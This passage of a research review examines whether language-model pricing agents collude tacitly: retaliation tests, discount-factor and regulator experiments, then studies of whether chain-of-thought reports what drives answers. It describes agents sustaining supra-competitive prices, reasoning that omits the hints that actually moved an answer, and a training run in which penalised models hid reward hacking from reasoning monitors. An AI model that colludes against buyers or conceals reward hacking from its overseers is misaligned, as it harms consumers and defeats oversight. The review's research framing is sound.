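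Two further checks help determine whether the rival's response is punishment. The first repeats the test on a placebo, the same model with instructions that future profit doesn't count, which leaves it no reason to collude. If the placebo lowers its price just as much after a cut, the original response isn't punishment. The second runs the test on a seller known to punish. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to hold the monopoly price and answer any clear cut with one period at the competitive price. After a forced cut from 1.92 to about 1.66, this rule should lower the rival's price by about 1.7 times the size of the cut, and they measured 1.72 times.

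### One punisher among nine models

Tran and Yu tested nine models without extra training. GPT-5.2 and the two gpt-oss models received Fish and colleagues' P1 instructions and kept plans files. The other six received a shorter prompt and kept brief notes. Prices in the table are on the 0-to-1 scale. The forced cut is 10 percent, except for Qwen3-8B, where it is the most profitable single-period cut.

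| Model | Price, total profit counts | Price, only current profit counts | Rival's response per unit of the cut | Responses mentioning price wars or retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 | not run | 0.42 | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 2.16 | 0.09 | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 2.16 | 0.14 | 0% |
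| Phi-4 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.54 | 0.02 | 2% |

Only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut. When the other seller's price was cut by 10 percent, GPT-5.2 lowered its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, compared with 0.37 for a seller that maximises current profit at the same prices. Over the following periods, its price was still lower by 0.49 to 0.83 per unit of the cut. With the placebo instructions, GPT-5.2 lowered its price by 0.45 per unit of the cut for one period and then returned to its old price.

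Qwen3-32B is the only other candidate for retaliation. When the forced cut was the most profitable size instead of 10 percent, the model responded by 0.51 per unit, more than the baseline. But it responded by 0.48 in the placebo, so protecting future profit does not explain its reaction.

Many of the other models charge high prices and ignore a rival that undercuts them. Their prices often depend on the currency unit. Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by 10 for the six models with the shorter prompt, testing Qwen3-8B both with and without written reasoning. A seller that had worked out how much it could safely charge would have multiplied its price by 10 too, but in six of the seven cases the price changed relative to the benchmarks.

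GPT-5.2's willingness to punish did not reliably produce a cartel. Both sellers settled at a stable price between the competitive and monopoly levels, and earned close to monopoly profit, in only two of its eight sessions. The stable prices in those sessions were about 1.81 and 1.87. Two other sessions settled at low prices, in one the sellers charged very different prices, and in two, prices were still falling when the session ended after 100 periods. Average profit was 1.14 times the competitive profit, not a statistically significant difference. Fish and colleagues' own GPT-5.2 runs lasted three times as long, so some of these sessions might have ended differently with more time.

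In the remaining session, both sellers held a price of about 2.56 and earned 13.7 each per period, well below the competitive profit of 22.3. One plan nevertheless aimed to defend this price by matching any competitor's price below 2.55. Matching can't deter a cut here as a punishment would, because if one seller cut its price by 10 percent and the other matched it, both would earn more, about 24 each.

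Tran and Yu also searched the final plans for rules about matching a rival's lower price. They found such a rule in 9 of GPT-5.2's 16 plans, but in only 8 of the 72 plans from the gpt-oss models with the ordinary long-run goal. One GPT-5.2 plan includes the instruction to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". Another includes the aim of "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". These are far more specific than the GPT-4 warnings about price wars, and after the forced cut, the sellers did what the rules describe. Since the average response was a full match, some sellers probably matched cuts without a written rule.

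To check that sessions far from a cartel were not driving the average, the researchers restored the two cartel-like sessions and forced six more price cuts in each. The rival matched every cut in full. Both prices usually recovered one period later in the first session, but in the second session, part of the cut lasted six periods.

### How much one sentence about price wars should count

GPT-5.2 is the only model that retaliates, and it mentions a price war or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. A rough calculation shows, however, that such a mention is only weak evidence of punishment.

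Suppose a reader knows that one agent in nine punishes but not which one. Any given agent then has an 11 percent chance of being the punisher, or odds of 1 to 8. Among the open models, the highest rate of mentioning price wars was 16 percent, for Qwen3-8B when it reasoned in writing before answering. If the other eight agents all mentioned them that often, the punisher would be 46/16, or 2.9, times as likely as any one of them to mention a price war in a given response. Reading one such response would raise the odds that its writer is the punisher to 2.9 to 8, a chance of only 26 percent.

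The result depends heavily on which rate of price-war mentions is used for comparison. The eight other models in the table mention price wars in about 3 percent of responses on average, and using that rate would raise the chance to about two in three. But much of that difference comes from how much a model writes. Qwen3-8B mentioned price wars in 1 percent of its responses without written reasoning and in 15 to 16 percent with it, and it did not punish in either case. The higher rate is therefore the fairer comparison for an agent that writes at length. Further mentions by the same agent add little evidence, since it may be copying its own notes.

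The calculation also includes only one punisher, GPT-5.2, so the 46 percent may be specific to that model. The Qwen3-8B sellers instructed to punish did so reliably, but almost none of their responses mentioned a price war or retaliation. Including them as a second punisher would halve the average rate among punishers to 23 percent and reduce the factor of 2.9 to 1.4.

### What models learn from different rivals

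Tran and Yu also trained small models to see how retaliation might arise. Most of these experiments use Qwen3-0.6B. Before training, it charged so much that it earned only 13 percent of the competitive profit. The model plays groups of eight sessions, and training makes a price more likely if it earned more than the group's average. Those earnings include later profits, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the model can learn from a rival's reaction to its prices. The trained sellers show what deterrence and enforcement look like in a language model, but they keep no notes and give only short answers, so there is no written reasoning to check.

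The researchers trained the model against three kinds of rival and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The last row shows the first of nine training runs.

| Rival in training | Price when paired with a copy | Profit per period | Response to a 10% cut, per unit | Effect of the cut on the cutter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 23.4 | 0.00 | −1.8 |
| A seller that copies its last price | 2.00 | 33.3 | 0.00 | +8.8 |
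| A seller that often undercuts | 2.00 | about 33 | 1.00 | −4.0 |

When the model played against a copy of itself, it learned the fixed markup of 0.5 described earlier. It did not react to its rival at all, probably because the copy never undercut it in any regular way, so it had nothing to learn from reacting.

The second rival starts at the monopoly price and then charges whatever the model charged one period earlier. A price cut wins customers for one period, and then the rival matches it. The model learned to keep its price high. A version that received no credit for later profits learned to undercut until prices were competitive, so the original model kept its price high because of the later consequences of cutting it. But the model never learned to retaliate, because this rival never cuts first.

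The third rival normally charges the monopoly price, but from the third period on it undercuts in about half of all periods, by 10 to 25 percent. If the model responds with a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the rival's own price, the rival doesn't undercut again for ten periods. This price war costs the model 27 percent of a period's competitive profit, but over a 16-period session the model earns about 5 percent more than it would by matching each cut.

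The model learned to match price cuts but not to respond with a price war. In each of nine training runs, it tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cut, and this kind of training can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries often enough. Matching also only requires copying a number from the prompt, but the price needed for a war isn't there. Larger models without this training, with up to 32 billion parameters, rarely tried a price war either.

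The model learned to wage price wars when the researchers forced price wars into its training. They replaced one in ten of its answers to a cut with a price war and rewarded the model as if it had chosen the price itself. By the end of four such runs, it chose a price war in 30 to 58 percent of its own answers. But in three of the runs, it did so mostly in situations like those in which the researchers had forced one. When paired with a copy at a price of 2.00, those three models matched a 10 percent cut once, and the cut was profitable. Only the fourth model's copies responded with a price war.

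### Equal profits with and without a threat

In the markets in the second and third rows of the last table, both sellers charge 2.00 in almost every period and earn about 33. An economist with the complete price record could not tell the two markets apart, and the regression would have almost no price variation to fit.

If one seller cuts its price to 1.80, it earns 42.1 in that period, a gain of 8.8. A deterred rival does nothing, so the first seller keeps the gain. An enforcing rival charges 1.80 in the next period, and the first seller loses 9.7 if it has gone back to 2.00 by then.

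Tran and Yu paired a deterred seller with an enforcing seller in one market, and both again charged 2.00. When the deterred seller was forced to cut its price, the enforcing seller matched the cut, and the deterred seller lost 10.9 over the following periods. The enforcing seller gained 8.9 when it was forced to cut, because its rival did not retaliate.

The first seller was deterred from cutting its price while it was learning, but "deterred" describes its current behavior less well. It learned to charge a high price when its rival matched its cuts, and it still charges 2.00 when paired with a rival that wouldn't respond at all. Its price therefore reflects past consequences, but there is no sign that it considers what its present rival would do.

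The enforcing seller doesn't seem to anticipate anything either. It learned to copy price cuts because doing so was profitable in the next period, when the undercutting rival had returned to the monopoly price. It copies price rises just as closely. The threat to other sellers is a by-product of this copying, so retaliation in the test isn't evidence that an agent intends to deter anyone.

The threat is also weak. The copies held a high price and also made a 10 percent cut unprofitable in only four of the nine training runs, and in two of those the cut was only narrowly unprofitable. In three others, the copies matched the cut, but it was still profitable because they took turns charging the low price and the seller that had cut first was often the cheaper one. In the last two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. Even in the first run, cuts of up to 5 percent were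 profitable despite being matched, because a price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price and a small cut that both sellers adopt raises both their profits.

### What a one-period cut can miss

The audit is the best available evidence on retaliation by language models, but its main positive result comes from few markets. GPT-5.2 played eight sessions with three forced 10 percent price cuts in each, and cuts within a session are not independent. If each session is treated as a single observation, the response is still at least 0.77 per unit, well above the baseline, so the finding that GPT-5.2 matches cuts is fairly secure. How often matching leads to a cartel is much less certain, and Tran and Yu chose the two sessions for the repeat test after seeing the prices in those sessions.

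The experiments also don't show what makes GPT-5.2 different. It was the only one of OpenAI's closed models tested in the pricing game, and it had plans files, which most of the open models lacked. High reasoning effort alone doesn't explain the difference, because gpt-oss-20b did not punish price cuts at high effort. The experiments did not include GPT-4, so the regression is still the only published evidence on whether the sellers that wrote the original warnings retaliated against each other.

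A single 10 percent cut can fail to reveal a seller that punishes only large or repeated cuts. It can also make a seller appear to punish its rival when it is only maximizing current profit. Suppose a seller charges 1.81 out of habit and pays attention to its rival only when something changes. If the rival's cut to 1.63 prompts it to work out its most profitable price, it will drop to 1.54. Its price then falls 1.5 times as much as the rival's, which looks like severe punishment. GPT-5.2, by contrast, matched cuts instead of undercutting them, as it had planned.

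Den Boer and colleagues object that a pair of Q-learning sellers can pass the forced-cut test without a punishment scheme, and the same objection applies to language model agents. Ruling this out would require checking every possible departure by either seller. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that the usual 15 prices already allow too many strategies to enumerate, so an exhaustive check is not feasible for a seller that can charge any price and rewrite its own plans.

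The results for trained models depend on the model and the training run. Qwen3-0.6B learned to be deterred in all three attempts, but copies of two other small models given the same training gradually lowered their prices below the competitive level. Of nine pairs of other models trained against the undercutting rival, only three enforced a high price. Larger models or longer training might lead to strategies that none of these models found.

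### Fear of a price war without retaliation

An agent can keep its price high to avoid a price war without retaliating when a rival cuts its price. The sellers trained against a price-copying rival show that a language model can learn to keep its price high because cuts were costly, yet never punish a cut. The lack of retaliation by the eight models therefore doesn't prove that Mistral-7B's remarks about price wars have no bearing on how it sets prices.

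The reply works only if the agent's own price depends on what it expects to happen later. Mistral-7B scored 0.75 on the price scale when its goal was total profit and 0.69 when its goal was current profit alone, a difference well within the margin of error. It also mentioned price wars almost as often under the current-profit goal, in 7 percent of responses compared with 9 percent under the total-profit goal. Mistral-7B may not have understood the new goal, but the result doesn't support the idea that its remarks explain its price.

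GPT-5.2, by contrast, lowered its price to the competitive level when only current profit counted, and the share of its responses that mentioned price wars or retaliation fell from 46 percent to 2 percent. It was also willing to match price cuts, so a GPT-5.2 seller facing a copy of itself would be right to expect retaliation. No one has established whether the GPT-4 sellers would have been right to expect it, so their warnings may have described a real danger, or each may have feared a response that its rival would never have made.

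## Changing the future consequences to see whether prices and plans respond

A seller that keeps its price high to avoid later losses should lower it when those losses matter less, or when its rival can no longer cause them. Experimenters have tested this by telling sellers how much future profit is worth, and by giving them rivals that can't see a price cut or don't react to one.

How far the price should fall depends on how far the discount factor drops. In the standard game, the threat of permanent competitive pricing can support the monopoly price of 1.92 at any discount factor above about 0.39. It can support a price of at most about 1.84 at a discount factor of 0.3, 1.73 at 0.2 and 1.60 at 0.1. At 0, it can't support any price above the competitive price of 1.47. A seller that weighs retaliation therefore doesn't need to change its price when its discount factor drops from 0.99 to 0.6.

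### A stated preference for earlier profit

Fish and colleagues tested a mild change on GPT-4. To create the instruction text P3, they replaced the opening goal of long-run profit in P2, the text that had produced the lower prices. The new goal is the highest profit over many periods, with the added statement that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". In a 1993 laboratory experiment, Feinberg and Husted found that people colluded less when they had to discount the future more, as theory predicts.

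The GPT-4 sellers did not react. Over 12 runs they charged 1.685 on average, compared with 1.689 under P2, and earned 28.3 per period instead of 28.6.

The agents' plans changed in the opposite direction from the one expected. A P3 plan was 1.7 times as likely as a P2 plan to mention a price war and 1.8 times as likely to express concern about one. Of the 94 sentences containing "price war", 91 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model think about it more, much as people who try to suppress a thought keep returning to it.

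The unchanged price is weaker evidence against foresight than it looks. Sellers with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.1 both prefer earlier profit, so a seller that fully understood P3 could have concluded that retaliation was still worth avoiding.

P3 sellers wrote about price wars at least as often as P1 sellers, yet they charged no more than P2 sellers, which makes it harder to infer prices from plans. However, the phrase appeared in at most 1.3 percent of P3 plans, and the reported significance (p < 0.001) is probably overstated because sellers copy their own notes from one period to the next.

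### Patience as a number

Keppo and colleagues made a much larger change. In the prompt, they list a discount factor next to the unit cost and tell the seller to maximise discounted profit. The discount factor is 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a myopic one. The model is a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers. Each condition has ten runs. A run ends when the sellers' prices have stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

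| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price | Average length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 periods |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 159 periods |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 periods |
| Two patient, one of which can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 periods |
| Two patient, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 periods |

The gap between patient and myopic pairs is large and consistent, with a standard deviation across runs of less than 0.03 in both conditions. Neither a fixed pricing habit nor a general reluctance to compete can explain it. Misjudged demand is also a poor explanation for this model, because the myopic pairs found the competitive price without seeing the demand formula. In a separate test, a single seller that had to learn demand from its own sales settled within about 1 percent of its most profitable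 price.

The patient sellers' reasoning fits their prices. One wrote that its discount factor "stresses future gains without engaging in a ruinous price war", and another justified a price of 1.79 as a way to avoid one. But the same reason also appeared alongside undercutting. In one run against the smaller model, the larger model mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times in the first 344 periods. It later moved to 1.75, below its rival's 1.80, and listed avoiding price wars among its reasons. Keppo and colleagues don't report how often myopic pairs used such language, so we can't tell from their quotations whether the text changed along with the price, as it did when Tran and Yu told GPT-5.2 to consider only current profit.

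In the mixed pair, the patient seller chose a sensible price but gave a doubtful explanation for it. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, it charged about 1.65 and the myopic seller charged about 1.60. The patient seller wrote that its price was optimal for "avoiding price wars with the opponent". But a myopic rival has no motive to punish anyone. It partly follows every price change, which a patient seller can exploit. If the rival always charged the best reply to the last price it saw, the patient seller would earn the most in the long run at about 1.64, making 23.7 per period instead of the competitive 22.3. Its actual price was almost exactly this, though that may be a coincidence. The benefit comes from pulling the rival's price up and has little to do with a price war.

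### Why the two experiments disagree

GPT-4 did not respond to P3's preference for earlier profit, while the DeepSeek model responded strongly to a discount factor of 0. The difference in wording alone could explain this, since future profit still has value under P3 but has none when the discount factor is 0. The models also differ in age and in how they were trained to reason, and neither study tested the other's wording on its own model.

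Textbooks on repeated games teach that patient firms can cooperate and impatient firms undercut each other, so a model could read a discount factor of 0 as an instruction to undercut, without working out what its rival would do. The myopic pairs could also have reached 1.47 just by looking for the highest current profit, without considering retaliation. Their price shows that the model can optimise for the present, but it doesn't explain why the patient sellers stopped at 1.80.

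Keppo and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, in five runs per condition, and its pricing looks less calculated. Myopic pairs charged 1.05, barely above cost, which earns each seller about 2.3 per period. A seller maximizing current profit against a rival at that price would charge about 1.33 and earn 7.9, so the myopic sellers were failing at their only goal. Patient pairs charged 2.31, which earns each seller 23.9, only slightly more than they would earn by competing.

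GPT-5-mini moved its price in the direction that theory predicts, but much too far both ways. A model that links patience with high prices and impatience with low ones would be expected to do this. Selling close to cost is also the textbook answer for sellers of identical products, but the products here are not identical.

The researchers write that their experiments, by design, do not identify the mechanism by which the agents collude. They take no position on whether the agents reason their way to high prices or retrieve them from training data.

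Keppo and colleagues write that prices rise steadily with the discount factor, but their main conditions use only 0 and 0.95. Testing values in between would help distinguish a seller that weighs retaliation from one that treats the number as a hint about how aggressive to be. The first could charge the same at 0.6 as at 0.95 but would have to give up part of its markup at 0.2, while the second would probably lower its price at 0.6 already.

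### Rivals that can't see a cut or don't respond steadily

A threat is worth less if the rival may not notice the price cut. Keppo and colleagues build this into their theory with a probability $\rho$ that the rival detects a cut. With the profits of the standard game, the discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price becomes

$$\frac{7.42}{7.42 + 11.46\,\rho}$$

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion is 0.39 if the rival notices every price cut, 0.56 if it notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. If the rival notices none, no amount of patience is enough.

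In the matching experiment, both sellers were patient but only one could see the other's prices. The average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. In the run described in detail, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices chose 1.60 early and stayed there. The other seller tried 1.65, but its rival didn't respond. It later tested lower prices and settled at 1.55, writing that its rival's steady price "allows for capturing additional market share by slightly undercutting".

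We would expect this response from a seller that had previously held back to avoid retaliation. It is also close to what a seller that ignored future profits would do, because the best single-period reply to a price of 1.60 is 1.53. The steady price may also have made demand easier to learn, as with Bichler and colleagues' constant opponent. The average is low partly because the seller with less information happened to choose a modest price and keep it.

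The results of pairing language models with Q-learning agents are harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues trained two Q-learning agents against each other, then matched one of them with a patient language model. Prices never settled, and after 1,000 periods the lower of the two prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 1.58 when it kept learning. The language model wrote about encouraging cooperation, then matched its rival's lower price. The researchers conclude that the Q-learning agent could not interpret the language model's signals.

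Poor training may be a simpler explanation. Under the reported settings, random experiments become rare after about 1,000 periods, so each Q-learning agent makes only about 250 of them during training. Calvano and colleagues' agents had 3,375 cells to fill in their Q-tables. An agent with so little experience might jump between prices for no good reason, leaving its rival without a high price to follow or a predictable punishment to avoid.

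Adding sellers also changed prices. Three patient sellers charged 2.00 and four charged 1.63. With five, prices never settled, and the lowest final price averaged 1.51. Keppo and colleagues compare all of these with a competitive price of 1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers join, to about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Against those benchmarks, prices were 46 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 23 percent with four and at least 15 percent with five. The paper reports 36, 11 and 3 percent.

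Sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could in theory have kept the monopoly price in all these markets, because the minimum discount factor required rises only to about 0.62 with five sellers. The fall in price therefore probably reflects the difficulty of settling on a common price, as the researchers also suggest. The agents wrote more about price wars as prices fell. Three sellers wrote about matching their competitors at 2.00, which is both the monopoly price for three sellers and a conveniently round number. Five sellers, who charged the lowest prices, wrote that undercutting "could lead to a price war" and that they wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

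### Telling sellers not to collude

An instruction to avoid collusion doesn't change the market or the profits available in it. To follow the instruction sensibly, a seller has to identify which prices are collusive, which requires some understanding of how its price affects customers and rivals.

Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, added a sentence telling sellers run by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to avoid "both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors". These sellers have no plans file, and the results are averages over all 300 periods of 20 runs. Riemer and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion but did not explain how. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* instead tested a warning to DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers that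 a regulator monitors the market and that sustained high prices may lead to penalties.

| Study | Sellers | Price without the added text | Price with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| Riemer and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* | DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
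| *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* | DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 | 1.40 | 1.45 |

The small DeepSeek model raised its average price from 1.669 to 1.900, and its profit fell from 27.4 to 24.4 per period. The price rise is probably real, but the fall in profit could be chance. Two sellers that both held a steady price of 1.90 would earn 33.7 each, so these sellers' prices must have varied a lot. Adding Wikipedia's account of how cartels work raised the average price to 2.07.

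Riemer and colleagues present this as evidence that a tendency to collude survives instructions against it, though they acknowledge that the sellers became less rational. Their other results make incompetence the better explanation. When they told the model to maximise demand, it charged 1.84 and sold 35.9 units per period, fewer than the 43.5 it sold when its goal was profit. A seller that understood that lower prices attract customers would have charged less and sold more. The model could lower its price when told to do so directly, and charged 1.32 when the instruction was to minimise prices.

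They also removed the business vocabulary from the prompt, calling the price X, the profit Y and the quantity sold Z, but kept the numbers and the market the same. The model then charged 2.83, close to the ceiling of 2.89, and earned only 7.2 per period. Its more reasonable prices in the ordinary version evidently depend much more on what it associates with words such as "price" and "competitor" than on the sales record.

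Another of their instructions recommended cooperating with the competitor and warned that undercutting "could start a pricing war". This model's average price was 1.66, practically the same as without the warning. By contrast, the warnings that Fish and colleagues implanted in GPT-4's plans visibly affected its prices.

GPT-5.4's average price of 1.474 is almost exactly the competitive price, which could mean that it followed the instruction or that it simply left its price alone. Riemer and colleagues start every market with a made-up first round in which both prices are within 0.05 of the competitive price, so a seller that kept its starting price would also end up there. The average was 1.474 under all three versions of the instruction, which is also consistent with GPT-5.4 not changing its price. Starting the markets at 1.80 would show whether GPT-5.4 can find the competitive price or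 only stays near it.

GPT-5-mini had no such starting point and set its price almost at cost, where each seller earns about 2.2 per period. It could have earned ten times as much by competing normally. The instruction clearly controlled its price, but the model priced as if "avoid collusion" meant "sell as cheaply as possible".

When the small DeepSeek model was told that the government was watching its behaviour, its thoughts or both, average prices were between 1.57 and 1.72, with no clear pattern. Actual fines, set by another copy of the model, hardly changed the price either. That copy was told to keep the fines small, and they took only about 4 percent of profit, so the result is little evidence of how the sellers would respond to serious losses.

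### A penalty the sellers don't know about

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* changes the profits themselves without telling the sellers. A hidden regulator deducts an amount that grows with how far, and for how long, prices have been above the competitive level, and the sellers see only the reduced profit. With the P1 instructions, their average price was 1.73 without the penalty and 1.51 with it, over seven runs per condition. The study did not test this difference for statistical significance, since its tests compare P1 with P2, but the size of the difference suggests that the sellers' prices respond to the profits they actually earn.

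The response still doesn't look like long-run calculation. Under the penalty formula, two sellers that kept to the same price would earn the most at about 1.65, where each keeps 26.9 per period after the deduction, compared with 23.7 at 1.51. Sellers that were deterred from undercutting each other before the penalty had good reason to stay well above 1.51 after it.

The plans show that sellers can respond to a consequence while misunderstanding its cause. A search of the plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" found no clear sign that any seller had noticed the regulator. One P1 seller charged 1.70 against a rival's 1.69, earned 26.16, and blamed the poor result on a "severe penalty for being undercut". Under the demand formula, its profit before the regulator's deduction would have been 29.9. Being undercut by one cent reduced its profit by only about 0.5, while the deduction took 3.7.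 The seller could have noticed the deduction because its prompt listed the units sold and the cost of each unit, and the margin multiplied by the units sold did not equal the profit shown.

The study reports that all three interventions reduced talk of price wars, from 1,610 sentences to 503 with the warning, 670 with the hidden penalty and 160 with a third seller. But the 1,610 sentences apparently come from 42 runs, and each of the other counts from 14. That works out to about 38 sentences per run without intervention, 36 with the warning and 48 with the penalty. P1 sellers wrote about price wars more often with the penalty than without it, while charging much less.

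Only adding the third seller clearly reduced such language, to 11 sentences per run. This seller is a simple program that picks a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 in each period, so it cannot punish a price cut or be deterred from making one. The two language models could still retaliate against each other, but with P1 they charged 1.33 on average, below the competitive price of 1.39 for two sellers facing this program. Losing the prospect of a stable high price explains a fall to 1.39, but not the further cut, which lowered each seller's profit from about 13.9 to 12.4 per period.

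## Whether written reasoning reports what moves the price

The seller that attributed a loss to undercutting was wrong about its market, because the hidden regulator had caused the loss. A language model's written reasoning can also misstate or omit what led to the model's own answer. Researchers have studied this mainly with exam questions, because they can easily add a possible influence to a question and see whether the answer changes.

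### Influences that the text leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a bias planted in the prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. Young (2026) recounts in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that the models could still reach correct answers after these edits, so some of the reasoning may have only justified an answer the model would have given anyway.

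Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the first approach quantitative in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint to each question and counted how often the reasoning mentioned the hint when the model followed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 frequently did not mention the hint. Later papers summarise the rates differently. Young reports that the models mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25 percent of the time, while Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put the rate below 20 percent.

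Many newer models write a long text, often called thinking, before a shorter answer for the user. Young compared the two in 12 models whose thinking anyone can read. Each prompt paired one of 498 questions with one of six misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. A keyword search of these cases found the hint in both texts in 32.4 percent, only in the thinking in 55.4 percent, only in the answer in 0.5 percent and in neither in 11.8 percent.

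The method probably exaggerates the gap. The thinking often runs to thousands of words or word fragments, so a keyword such as "source" or "pattern" is more likely to appear there than in a short answer. Young also counts every wrong answer that matches the hint as influenced by it, although the model might have made some of those mistakes without a hint. Still, the difference between 55.4 and 0.5 percent is too large for these problems to fully explain. The models varied widely. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer in 19.6 percent of cases. For gpt-oss-120b, which Tran and Yu also tested as a seller, the figure was 93.0 percent, and none of its 819 visible answers contained a keyword.

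Written reasoning can leave out an influence and still be accurate in what it does say. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model computes many things in parallel, so any written account has to compress and select. On this view, explanations classified as unfaithful in hint experiments are often only incomplete. A seller that writes about price wars may really expect retaliation without mentioning that it also tends to repeat its last price. But the omission is misleading if the habit alone sets the price.

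Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions without planting anything. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", so that exactly one answer in each pair is yes. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times, with reasoning. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if three conditions held:

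- The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other.
- It leaned towards yes, or towards no, across all questions of that type.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash concluded from their hemispheres that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again. In the printed example, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart. Either argument could pass for sincere reasoning if read alone.

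The rates ranged from 13.49 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.37 percent. When the researchers collected ten times as many answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76 percent of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria, so most are not due to chance. These low rates are compatible with the hint experiments, because the test catches only one kind of unfaithfulness, and a model that answers both questions correctly passes regardless of what it wrote. Arcuschin and colleagues also caution that they haven't established whether the answer or the argument came first. Rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then lead it to a different answer.

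Similarly, Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek seller cited avoiding price wars even when it undercut its rival. Because the seller used this reason to support both holding its price and cutting it, the reason alone can't explain either choice.

### When the answer depends on the reasoning

Written reasoning can still be useful. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that most safety work doesn't require it to be completely accurate. The paper suggests treating the text less as the model's account of itself and more as a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or memory. If a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, the steps must contain some of the information it uses to reach the answer.

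Jia and Mu tested how strongly a model's written reasoning constrains its answer. They took questions the model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. If it still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined the result. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the change led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning problems. Its accuracy without interference was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent, respectively.

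The three sets differed in the kind of change as well as in difficulty, so Jia and Mu also changed numbers in the hard set's multi-step arithmetic problems. The error rate there was 64.5 percent, about 16 times the rate for the same kind of change in school mathematics. Some of the wrong answers may be ordinary slips, which are more common on hard questions, but the inserted content reappeared more often in the continuations that went wrong. The pattern held for a small Llama model but was weaker for a small model trained to reason, which more often avoided the planted errors. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than most of the seller models that write about price wars.

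*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) accepts that a model's written reasoning can be part of its computation on difficult tasks, and concludes that researchers should judge faithfulness one task at a time. It also warns that on some tasks, models improve when they produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering, perhaps because the extra text gives them more room to compute. So a seller that prices better with written reasoning than without it might not be using the meaning of what it writes.

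Working out a profitable price from a hundred periods of sales is difficult, and GPT-4 often failed at it without its notes. Repeating last period's price, as Bichler and colleagues' Gemini sellers usually did when they saw the full record, takes no reasoning. Reasons written next to an unchanged price are therefore the most likely to have had no effect on the price, and in a settled market with high prices, most reasons accompany unchanged prices.

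Training can further weaken the link between written reasoning and behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the penalty for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model kept writing about hacks at roughly the same rate. A firm that penalised its pricing agents for mentioning price wars might likewise get agents that mention them less but charge the same prices.

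### Plans, reasons and hidden thoughts

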